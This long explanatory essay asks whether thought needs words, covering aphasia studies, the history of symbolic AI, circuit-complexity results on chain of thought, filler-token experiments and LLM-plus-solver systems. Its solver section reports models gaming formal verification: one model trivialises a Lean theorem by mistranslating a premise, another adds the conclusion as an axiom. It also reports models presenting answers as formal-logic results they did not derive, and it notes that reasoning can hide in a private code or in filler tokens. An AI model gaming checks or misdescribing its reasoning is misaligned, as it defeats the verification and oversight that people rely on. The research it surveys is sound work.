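A person may put a thought into words only after having it in some other form, so even a perfect transcript wouldn't show that thinking happens in words. People who have lost language offer a more direct test. Aphasia is an impairment of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Severe cases affect both words and grammar, in understanding as well as speech.

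*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many cases of people with severe aphasia who can still reason. Some can solve mathematical problems, reason about cause and effect, and do formal logic, and some can work out what another person believes. The researchers who tested them checked that the impairment affected language itself, since a person who had lost only the ability to hear or pronounce words might still think in them. One person who can calculate without language is enough to show that calculation doesn't require it, at least in an adult who has already learned how.

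The same review describes brain scans of healthy people. Researchers first locate each person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person understands sentences with activity during a similar task without meaningful language. These areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, respond to speech, writing and sign language, and are also active when people produce language. The researchers then scan the person during a different task. The language areas stay largely inactive when people do arithmetic, formal logic or working memory tests, or read computer code. Many of these tasks instead activate the multiple demand network, which responds to difficult tasks of many kinds.

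Brain scans can show that an area is active during a task, but studies of patients with damage to that area help test whether the task requires it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language areas are active when people make sense of events without words, but that people can do so without those areas. From the scans alone, it would have been easy to conclude that understanding events requires language.

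Other researchers have found a closer link between language loss and poor reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, report that people with worse aphasia also do worse on two demanding tests. In Raven's Matrices they complete visual patterns, and in the other test they have to discover a rule for sorting cards. Fedorenko and colleagues expect some such associations, because a single injury can damage both language areas and the nearby areas that support reasoning. This explains the association without making reasoning depend on words. If reasoning did depend on words, it would be hard to explain why some patients with severe aphasia still reason well.

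Baldo and colleagues also describe impaired reasoning in people with language delay, where damage to neighbouring brain areas is a less obvious explanation. But a child who misses out on language also misses much of what other people could have taught them, so poor reasoning may come from a lack of knowledge or practice. Some deaf children grow up for years with little access to spoken or signed language. Fedorenko and colleagues note that this harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning, yet people who grew up this way can still learn mathematics and build chains of cause and effect.

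In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull rejects Fedorenko and colleagues' conclusion altogether. He argues that language creates thoughts, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. He bases this on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, and calls it a conjecture. The conjecture could be true of some thoughts, perhaps including many of those people care about most, but it doesn't explain how patients who have lost their language can still do logic.

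The evidence from aphasia is a problem for the view that people reason in English, but not for Fodor's view, because his inner language is not one that people speak. The evidence also doesn't undermine the hypothesis that thinking is symbol manipulation. Fedorenko and colleagues list as an open question whether thought relies on symbols, on representations like those in neural networks, or on a combination.

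### What words and notation add

Words may help people think even if people can also think without them. Repeating a phone number under one's breath keeps it in memory until one can dial it, and inner speech may support harder kinds of thinking in a similar way. In work that Ericsson and Simon review, Sokolov recorded electrical activity in the speech apparatus while people silently worked on Raven's Matrices. The activity increased as the items became harder. People seemed to solve the easy items mainly by sight, but on the difficult ones they named some features of the figures. Sokolov thought naming drew their attention to features they would otherwise have missed.

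Muscle activity might only accompany thinking, so some experimenters have tried to block inner speech. If people need to talk to themselves to solve a problem, making them say something irrelevant should interfere. In one experiment on visual reasoning, teenagers either described to themselves how the figures were alike or different, rhythmically repeated the German word for "one", or sang "la, la". All three groups solved about as many problems in about the same time, which suggests that the task was mainly nonverbal. But a fourth group, who had to describe the figures aloud, solved more problems and took longer. This is one old experiment on one kind of problem, so it can't rule out a larger role for inner speech in tasks that require remembering a sequence of words or numbers.

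Words may matter more while people are learning. Some children can't at first see that two sets of objects share a relation, such as a larger object beside a smaller one. Fedorenko and colleagues cite studies in which calling the larger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby" helped them succeed, because the labels direct attention to size. The researchers doubt that such thinking depends on language, since the brain's language areas are already distinct from its reasoning areas in young children. A label can still help a child notice a relation that the child then reasons about without words.

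Putting knowledge into words can also make it harder to use. In an experiment by Hendrix (1947), people who had to state a principle after learning it became worse at applying it to new cases. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people may not have stored what they learned as a statable rule, so the request made them construct one that didn't match what they had learned. *The cost of language* describes a general trade-off, in which language is good at condensing information but inefficient for conveying complex relations that the listener doesn't already know.

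Exact numbers are the clearest example of how condensing information helps. It is hard to tell nine dots from ten at a glance, and harder to remember the difference once they are gone. The word "nine" preserves the exact number. Fedorenko and colleagues accept this use of language, but point out that the numeral "9" would work as well, and that mathematical reasoning produces no response in the language areas. The advantage seems to come from having a separate symbol for each number, which prevents confusion between nine and ten. Discrete symbols in general provide this benefit, including English words.

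Written notation adds permanence. A person multiplying 17 by 45 on paper can write 315, then 450, and add them without keeping either in memory. The written numbers meet all three conditions for a faithful carrier. A person might manage this multiplication mentally, but multiplying two ten-digit numbers without paper would soon overwhelm working memory, which holds about four items.

The human evidence therefore suggests that words help people think, but that much of this thinking takes place in some other form. Words can help people direct their attention and keep results in mind, and writing can let them extend a line of thought far beyond what memory allows.

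Scans of human brains can't show whether a language model also reasons separately from language. Infants and many animals solve problems without language, so human reasoning has sources other than text. A model trained mainly on text learns about language, arithmetic and objects such as cups largely from the same material, though its training might still separate reasoning from language.

People and models also differ in how they can carry a result from one step to the next. A person can remember 315 while working out 450 and then think about both again, without saying or writing anything. A standard transformer can return a result to its lower layers only by writing it, so it may need words between steps even if the form in which it computes each step is very unlike words. Staying silent made no difference to how many of Karpf's problems people solved, whereas Wei and colleagues' models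 did much better on mathematics when they wrote their steps. A closer human comparison is long multiplication on paper, although even then a person can keep some results in mind without writing them down.

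## Why symbolic AI fell short

A person doing long multiplication on paper uses a lot that never appears on the page, such as knowing which digits to multiply next and sensing when an answer is far too big. Classic symbolic programs had nothing like this. Their programmers had to put everything into symbols, including things people use without noticing, and this caused much of symbolic AI's trouble. A language model also works through written steps, but it has a trained network to fill the gaps between them, so it may escape some of that trouble.

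### Too many possible steps

The rules of logic determine which steps a program may take, but not which steps are worth taking. If a program has ten steps to choose from at every point and the solution is ten steps long, there are $10^{10}$, or ten billion, possible sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second gets through them in under three hours. If the solution is twenty steps long, there are $10^{20}$ sequences, and the same computer needs about three million years. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Researchers call this rapid growth in the number of sequences combinatorial explosion.

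Newell, Shaw and Simon understood the problem from the start. They called exhaustive search the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce all the books in the museum. They instead gave the Logic Theorist heuristics, rules of thumb for picking promising steps. A heuristic that leaves two options out of ten at each step cuts a ten-step search from ten billion sequences to 1,024, but a twenty-step search still has about a million. Heuristics that worked for logic were no use for chess, and general ones such as means-ends analysis were too weak for large problems. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill argued, in an official British review of the field, that combinatorial explosion would stop programs that solved toy problems from solving real ones.

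The early programs relied on the assumption that correct rules and a few general heuristics would be enough to find a path. A language model relies instead on what it has learned, which serves as a heuristic by making a few continuations far more likely than the rest. Its tree of possible texts is far larger than the trees those programs searched, since it chooses each token from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000, but it never explores the whole tree.

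If a model never goes back, one wrong choice can spoil everything after it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all ten steps right only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). A reasoning model can improve on this by checking its work and trying another approach, which is a limited form of the search used in symbolic AI.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program to work out the effects of actions by logical deduction, but found it hard to deduce that most things stay the same when an action occurs.

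The three cups are enough to show why. Suppose a program has four facts about a situation $s$: the red cup is on the left, the green cup is in the middle, the blue cup is on the right, and the lamp is on. It also has rules for one action, swapping the left and middle cups. If $s'$ is the situation after the swap, the rules are

$$\text{At}(x, \text{left}, s) \to \text{At}(x, \text{middle}, s'), \qquad \text{At}(x, \text{middle}, s) \to \text{At}(x, \text{left}, s').$$

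The program can now prove that the green cup is on the left and the red cup is in the middle. It can't prove that the blue cup is still on the right, or that the lamp is still on. The original facts are about $s$, and no rule carries those two over to $s'$. The programmer has to add rules that do, called frame axioms:

$$\text{At}(x, \text{right}, s) \to \text{At}(x, \text{right}, s'), \qquad \text{LampOn}(s) \to \text{LampOn}(s').$$

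Every kind of action may need an axiom for every property it does not change. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, that could mean almost 100,000 axioms to state what stays the same. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem in an example about making a phone call, where they had to add an assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

As a shortcut, programmers soon had the program assume that an action changes only what its description lists. This removes most of the axioms, but it works only if the list is complete. If the red cup has a spoon in it and the program moves the cup, it updates the cup's location but not the spoon's, unless somebody has written a rule about things inside cups. Logicians have since found compact ways to state what stays the same, but no general way to decide which of an action's countless possible side effects deserve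 attention.

The frame problem is evidence against the assumption that the symbols contain or imply everything the next step depends on. A language model doesn't need this assumption. When it writes "green, red, blue" after the swap, it keeps the blue cup in place without an axiom and leaves out the lamp. If someone later asks about the lamp, the model can use attention to go back to the original description, and it has learned from human writing that moving cups doesn't switch off lamps. The written line is incomplete, but this usually does no harm. However, the model has no proof that the lamp is on, so it lacks the certainty that McCarthy and Hayes wanted.

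### What experts could not write down

By the 1970s many researchers had decided that programs needed more knowledge of their subject. They interviewed specialists, turned the answers into if-then rules, and called the resulting programs expert systems. One of the best known was MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. With about 450 rules, it did as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors.

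Rules like these were slow and expensive to get, a difficulty that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. They also left out much of what the experts knew, as William Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight but didn't include the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. Without that reason, neither a student nor the program could work out when an exception might be justified.

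Another of MYCIN's rules helped to identify the bacteria in a patient with meningitis who was also an alcoholic. The rule listed the condition that the patient was over 17 before the condition about alcohol. Because MYCIN checked conditions in order, it never asked whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule's writers chose this order using their common sense about children, but the program contained only the order and not the reason for it.

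The experts were willing to explain their work, but Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that practice leaves people with less to report. The people who know most about a task may therefore be the least able to describe how they do it. Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people can use but can't state.

In 1984 Doug Lenat tried to remove the bottleneck by starting Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had more than 24 million rules and assertions and had taken over 1,000 person-years, but it still could not learn the rest of common sense by reading. Cyc had passed its original target about a hundredfold, so it is poor evidence that common sense is a list of manageable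 length, although one could argue that it needed even more rules.

The builders of expert systems assumed that an expert's knowledge could be written as explicit rules. A language model doesn't need anyone to write such rules, because it learns from texts in which people use their knowledge, including parts they never spell out. But the model faces the same difficulty when it writes out its reasoning, because it has to put into words what it may have learned only as a pattern in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If it writes "this looks like a bacterial infection", for example, it states a judgment but not the features of the case that led to it. Later steps can use the judgment but can't check it from the text alone.

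### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus believed that more rules would never be enough. He first set out his case in *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and expanded it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The assumptions he attacked included that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information, and that all knowledge can be put into formal terms. McCarthy kept the assumption about knowledge but not the one about the mind, since he wanted machines to reason by logic whether or not people do.

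Dreyfus argued that beginners at chess or driving follow rules, but experts mostly see what the situation calls for and respond. An experienced driver at a junction doesn't have to dismiss the colour of the other cars' seats as irrelevant, because it never comes to mind. A program that works entirely by rules has to either consider every fact it has or use a rule to select the relevant ones. But whether that rule fits depends on the situation, so the program needs another rule for when to apply it, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, goals and culture already make some things stand out, and that this background was not another set of facts that programmers could add.

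The regress shows that something has to act without first looking up a rule, but not that it has to be a person, since a computer also carries out its most basic instructions without consulting any others. A machine doesn't always need a human sense of relevance either. Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. But in 1997 Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining around 200 million positions a second, which is nothing like expert play as Dreyfus described it.

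A language model avoids the regress because it doesn't look up rules for relevance; training has shaped which parts of the text its attention draws on. Dreyfus still doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and had something like a human body. That doubt is much harder to maintain now that models trained mostly on text can handle a wide range of questions. His description of skill holds up better, because what a model has learned about relevance is largely in its weights, and its chain of thought shows what the model picked out much more readily than why it did so.

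### Symbols that had to hold everything

These difficulties all arose because programmers expected the symbols to hold everything: which step to try, what hadn't changed, what the experts knew, and what mattered. This worked for the Logic Theorist because the premises and rules of a logic problem contain everything needed to solve it, but hardly any everyday problem is stated that completely.

In a language model, the learned network supplies relevance and background knowledge between one written step and the next. A written line can leave out the lamp, the spoon and the reasons for a diagnosis and still lead to a sensible next line. The history of symbolic AI is therefore weak evidence against the idea that words can carry a line of thought. It is much stronger evidence that they can't do all the work of thinking. (Whether the programs' symbols meant anything to the programs was a separate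 complaint.)

The network's additions can also be wrong. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, describe a puzzle in which Bob is smart and all smart people are green. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether Bob is white. It correctly worked out that he is green, then reasoned that people in such puzzles typically have one main colour, and concluded that he isn't white. Nothing in the puzzle stops him from being both, so the right answer was "unknown". The assumption would have been reasonable in ordinary conversation. The model wrote it down, so a reader can catch the mistake, but a model can also rely on an assumption it never writes.

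### Where explicit symbols succeeded

Explicit symbols worked well where people could state everything relevant. XCON, an expert system at Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which components belonged in each customer's computer. It reduced a job that could take 90 days to about 90 minutes. Computer algebra systems, which manipulate equations by exact rules, are still standard tools.

The most demanding success is machine-checked proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a fully machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. Lean, a system now popular with mathematicians, works in a similar way. The user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. The steps can come from a mathematician's intuition or a neural network, because a bad step makes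 the proof fail instead of producing a false theorem.

Language models have become good at writing for such checkers. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave 303 logic problems in English to two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to translate the problem into Lean and prove the conclusion either true or false. When GPT-5 did both in one pass, Lean accepted 98 to 99% of its files. But the models could also report that they were unable to prove either answer, and did so in 27 to 43% of cases, so the acceptance rate is higher than the share of problems solved. When the models gave an answer, they were right 94 to 98% of the time. Models from the GPT-4 generation had proved only 10 to 15% of problems when they had to translate and prove in one pass.

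In this arrangement, the network searches for the steps and the symbolic system verifies them. A Lean proof carries its reasoning faithfully, much as the Logic Theorist's proofs did, because the kernel needs nothing that isn't in the file. But the kernel can check only what follows from the formal statements, not whether those statements match the English.

### Translating words into logic

Other systems leave the deduction to a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formal statements. The language model only has to translate the problem into those statements, but the translation has to be exact. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that if a model translates the same verb as "like" in one place and "likes" in another, the solver treats them as two unrelated relations.

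In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often translation fails on puzzles from the American law school admission test. In one experiment GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote one program per puzzle and had two chances to repair it if it wouldn't run. After repairs, 97.4% of the programs ran, but only 46.9% of those gave the right answer, so the system got 45.7% of the puzzles right. About 95% of the failures were programs that ran but gave the wrong answer.

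Nearly all of this failure lies in the translation. The solver follows the logic it receives, and in a larger test it ran out of time on only one of 4,600 programs. A few apparent failures may come from the test, since the researchers found mistakes in nine of its 230 questions. Allowing a third repair got slightly more programs to run but reduced the share of correct answers to 36.5%. That drop suggests that the figures are noisy and that a repair can make a program run without making it represent the puzzle more accurately.

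Each puzzle has exactly one correct option, so some bad translations can be detected because the solver finds that no option fits or that several do. Ni and colleagues had GPT-4o write twenty translations per puzzle, discarded those that failed this check and took a vote among the rest, which raised accuracy to 78%. With GPT-5.2, the same method reached 93.9%. Better models translate much better, but the solver also helps them less. Kimi K2.5, another recent model, scored 95.7% with an ordinary chain of thought and 95.4% with the solver.

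Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found a similar result for four leading models on three standard sets of logic problems, where using a solver changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. The solver helped more on problems they built to need longer deductions. For problems of one or two steps, accuracy was 95.3% with a chain of thought and 96.0% with a solver. At 14 to 17 steps, it was 59.3% and 73.7%. They blame the solver systems' decline on translation, because longer problems give a model more chances to name something inconsistently, but they don't report how many such errors occurred. They also warn that their problems began as logical formulas, which may favour the solver.

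The small model GPT-5-nano answered 98.8% of the problems in one standard set correctly with a chain of thought, but only 45.0% when it had to translate them for a solver. It could evidently reason in English about many problems that it couldn't put into acceptable logic.

Those test problems state everything a solver needs, but real documents don't. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examined real confidentiality agreements, using an existing dataset that pairs clauses with statements and records whether each statement follows. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 71 statements that had counted as following from their clauses no longer did. One clause, for example, restricts the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. A reader who concludes that nobody may use the information for purposes not stated in the agreement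 is also assuming that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

The models often failed to write such assumptions into the logic, despite instructions to do so. With a solver, the five models scored between 42% and 75% on the enlarged and relabelled dataset, where answering "neutral" every time would have scored 48%. All five did better when they judged the logical formulas themselves, apparently by filling in what the translation had left out. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues regard this as unfaithful reasoning, since the models presented their answers as the results of formal logic. The old bottleneck has also moved to the models, which can use the background knowledge but have trouble writing it all down.

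Kim and colleagues describe what a model may do when a rule like this is missing. In one problem, a premise is about someone winning at a place, and the conclusion is about that person winning at an event held there. Connecting them takes a rule that the problem doesn't state. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the event, after noting in its chain of thought that this would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but couldn't complete the proof, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted both proofs, although GPT-5 still answered "uncertain".

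Their other results cast some doubt on the claim that translation is always to blame. When models translated and proved in one pass, another language model judged the translation faithful in 95 of 124 wrong answers (77%). A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, but some of the test problems had contradictory premises or wrong labels, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The judging model also missed errors, including a translation that turned a design by Max into a design that Max adores.

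The position paper *Beyond Rationalization* proposes that in logical tasks a chain of thought should count as algorithmic reasoning only if it corresponds to a computation that a solver can run. This would make the deduction easy to verify, but it would exclude a lot of good reasoning in English, and a bad translation from English into the solver's language could still pass the check.

### Two readings of the history

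Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave an influential account of what went wrong in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers kept building in their own understanding of the problem. This helped for a while, but search and learning, general methods that could exploit more computing power, eventually worked better. On this reading, symbolic AI's mistake was writing the knowledge by hand, not using discrete symbols. Deep Blue's search through chess positions is one of Sutton's examples of success. A chain of thought that a model has learned to write through reinforcement learning also fits his lesson well.

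Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. In 2025 he claimed that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated him, because they do better when they can write and run code. The program that runs the code follows explicit rules, so the whole system is a hybrid.

The solver studies give some support to both Sutton and Marcus. In 2023, Logic-LM used a solver to raise GPT-4's accuracy on one set of logic problems by 11.6 percentage points. In tests by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, GPT-5 gained 0.06 points on the same kind of problems. The comparison is imperfect, because Logic-LM could revise its translations and the newer systems couldn't, but GPT-5 was already getting 98.6% right without a solver. Sutton's account would predict this. Marcus can point to the problems with 14 to 17 steps, where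 the solver still added 14 points.

The two accounts also conflict less than Sutton's and Marcus's reputations suggest. Sutton objects to building in knowledge of a particular subject, and a code interpreter contains very little of that. Marcus is right that running code is symbol manipulation, but in these hybrids the network determines when to use code, writes it and interprets the result, which are tasks at which hand-written rules failed.

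## What writing steps down lets a language model compute

A language model can do more successive steps than its layers allow by writing text and reading it back, without a solver or a code interpreter. To work out how much computing power this adds, theorists treat a transformer as a machine that answers yes-or-no questions of any length, and prove which kinds of question it can answer when it writes nothing, a little or a lot.

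### The limit on a single pass

The number of layers limits how many successive steps fit into one forward pass, and a longer question doesn't add layers. Within each layer, though, the model works on all the tokens at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that this makes a transformer resemble a circuit, which passes bits through gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

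Theorists group problems by how the circuits that solve them grow with the length of the input, $n$. In the first three classes below, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$:

- $\mathrm{AC}^0$ circuits have a fixed depth, however long the input. Their AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. They can't determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.
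- $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits also have a fixed depth, but can use gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. This allows them to count, so they can tell odd from even.
- $\mathrm{NC}^1$ circuits use gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow with the logarithm of $n$. The logarithm (to base 2) is about 10 for a thousand inputs and 20 for a million.
- P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if each step depends on the one before.

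In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. They suggest that any design as easy to run in parallel would have similar limits. If so, these limits are hard to remove, because running in parallel also makes it practical to train very large models.

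Most theorists believe that many problems in $\mathrm{NC}^1$ and P lie outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved it. Many results about what transformers can't do in one pass depend on this conjecture.

### How power grows with the number of steps

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ tokens can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can. In the construction, each token is the output of one gate. Suppose a circuit reverses its first input with a NOT gate and then combines the result with its second input in an AND gate. Given 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate. In the next pass it attends to that 1 and to the second input, and writes 1 for the AND gate. Each pass only has to look up at most two bits and compute one gate. The model can read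 the bits it has written in its lowest layer, just as it reads the question, so the circuit can be far deeper than the model.

The number of steps matters a great deal. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different amounts of writing allow:

| Steps written | If $n$ is 1,000 | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
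| None | 0 | Nothing outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
| In proportion to $\log n$ | About 10 | Little more, if anything |
| In proportion to $n$ | About 1,000 | Any task of keeping track of something with a fixed number of possible states |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | A million for $n^2$ | Exactly the problems in P |

Li and colleagues explain why short chains add so little. A chain of 10 bits has only 1,024 possible versions, so a shallow circuit can examine all of them at the same time and keep the one in which every bit is what the model would have written. This doesn't work for a chain of 1,000 bits, which has far too many versions.

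More writing continues to help after that. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable budget of at least $n$ steps, a slightly larger budget lets transformers solve problems they couldn't solve before. For example, they can solve more problems with $n^{1.01}$ steps than with $n$. The proof doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves similar results for steps in standard mathematical notation, which are closer to ordinary working than single bits. To evaluate 2 × (3 + 4) − 5, the model writes 2 × 7 − 5, then 14 − 5, then 9. On each line it does one operation and copies whatever is still needed, so it can work out the next line from that line alone. A transformer with five layers can do this for expressions of any length, if the arithmetic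 wraps around at a fixed prime number so that every number is a single token. Without written steps, and assuming that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathrm{NC}^1$, no fixed number of layers is enough unless the model becomes enormously wide as expressions get longer.

These theorems describe what a transformer could do with perfectly chosen weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's model also uses a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered design, and Li and colleagues build the circuit's wiring into the model in advance. The theorems don't guarantee that training will find such weights, but in Feng and colleagues' experiments, small three-layer transformers learned to write nearly perfect solutions to arithmetic problems, sets of equations and two other tasks. Models that had to answer immediately mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers. A model trained on expressions with up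 to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18, which suggests that it had learned a procedure and not just a set of answers.

### Tracking five cups

The earlier example of three cups shows how a written line can replace a hidden state, but it doesn't show that a model needs the written line, because $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits can track three or four cups through any number of shuffles. But the computer scientist David Barrington proved in 1986 that combining rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in $\mathrm{NC}^1$. So if $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathrm{NC}^1$, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through arbitrarily many shuffles in a single pass.

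Suppose the cups start as red, green, blue, yellow, white. Someone swaps the first and fourth cups, then the second and fifth. A model could write:

1. yellow, green, blue, red, white
2. yellow, white, blue, red, green

Five cups can stand in $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$ different orders. Picking out one of them takes $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits, so the answers to seven yes-or-no questions would be enough. One line of five words therefore holds everything about the past that matters. The cups might have reached this order after two shuffles or two thousand, but the next shuffle will have the same effect either way. The model can find the next shuffle in the question, so it needs nothing from its earlier hidden states. For this task the text is a complete carrier. (Other tasks have states that no short line can hold.)

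Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this task in which each step can rearrange all five items. Only the models that could read their earlier steps learned the task well. Without written steps, models were right about 20% of the time in most tests, no better than guessing one of five. In a separate test, they trained models to predict the intermediate arrangements but didn't let them read those arrangements back. These models also did poorly, so seeing fewer worked examples doesn't explain why the models without written steps failed.

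A large model might still manage without writing. It could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one remains. Each round roughly halves the number of shuffles, so a hundred shuffles take seven rounds and a thousand take ten. A model with a hundred layers seems to have enough layers for this, so the failure of Li and colleagues' small models partly reflects what small models learn. The case for writing is stronger for problems with no known shortcut of this kind, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit. When such a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, a model that solves it reliably has to use what it writes. It could still write in a private code, since the mathematics requires only a different label for each state.

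### Dots in place of words

Writing also gives a model more positions at which to compute, which could help even if the words were meaningless. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots. In their task, 3SUM, the model has to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero when it adds each digit position separately and ignores carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items add up to zero because the first digits sum to 10, the second digits also sum to 10, and dropping the carry leaves 0 in each position.

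A list of 12 items contains 66 pairs and 220 triples, which is a lot for a small model to check at once. But the model can check each pair independently of the others. It can add the two items of one pair at each dot, and in the next layer check whether some third item completes the pair.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model on 10 million examples. Half of the examples included the written sums of the pairs, and the other half contained only dots. On lists of 12 items of three digits each, the model scored 100% when it had dots. A model trained to answer immediately scored 66%, close to guessing, despite training for five times as long. To check that the model was computing at the dots, the researchers froze most of it and retrained the last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them.

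Dots worked only when the training examples included written solutions whose parts could be done in parallel. Training on dots alone gave no benefit. When later steps in the written solutions depended on earlier results, the training failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs.

Dots give a model more positions where it can compute in parallel, but no more layers to compute through in sequence. Unlike a written line such as "yellow, white, blue, red, green", a dot carries no result back to the first layer, because it is the same whatever the model has worked out. Meaningless tokens therefore can't replace written results when a task needs more successive steps than the layers allow.

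Pfau and colleagues noted that a transformer with a polynomial number of dots can't solve anything outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, but they didn't know whether it could solve everything inside. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that it can in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that such tokens let models with limited precision solve problems they otherwise couldn't. They also found that a two-layer transformer could learn to tell odd from even with these tokens but seemed unable to without them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the main results hold for several types of attention and model widths.

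When Pfau and colleagues wrote, dots hadn't helped commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but filler does help some newer models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had no special training for this. On short chains of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them, it improved only from 21% to 24%. Dots, counting and the alphabet all worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Brauer and colleagues also cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

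The chains of equations are a serial task, but they needn't contradict the theory, because each chain has only about four dependent steps, few enough to fit within the layers of a large model. Brauer and colleagues looked inside DeepSeek V3 by converting its hidden states into tokens at every layer. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote its working, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The dots seem to give the model more room within a single pass, while writing a value lets it start again from that result.

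The model also relies on what it stores at the dots. For pairs of similar equation problems, the researchers took the stored vectors at the dots in one problem and put them into the other. This changed the second answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the first problem's answer. A reader couldn't learn any of this from the dots themselves. The results also support Wang's point about ordinary chains of thought, that a better answer doesn't by itself show whether the words or the extra computation helped.

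### Where written steps help in practice

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions to see how much a chain of thought helps on different kinds of task. The large gains were mostly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, models did almost equally well with and without a chain of thought, unless an equals sign appeared in the question or the response.

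This is roughly what the theory predicts. Recalling which enzyme breaks down starch takes few successive steps, but solving an equation may take many. Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that much of the gain came from carrying it out. Writing helped most with the part that a symbolic program does, though a symbolic solver did that part better than the model did.

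Sprague and colleagues studied models that were prompted to write out their steps. A reasoning model that has learned to check its work and try other approaches might benefit from doing so on a wider range of tasks. When the steps don't help, their results also can't show whether the model didn't need them or needed them but used them badly.

### What rounding to a word does

Writing returns a result to the bottom of the stack, but a redesigned model could do the same with a vector. Words also have the advantage of being discrete.

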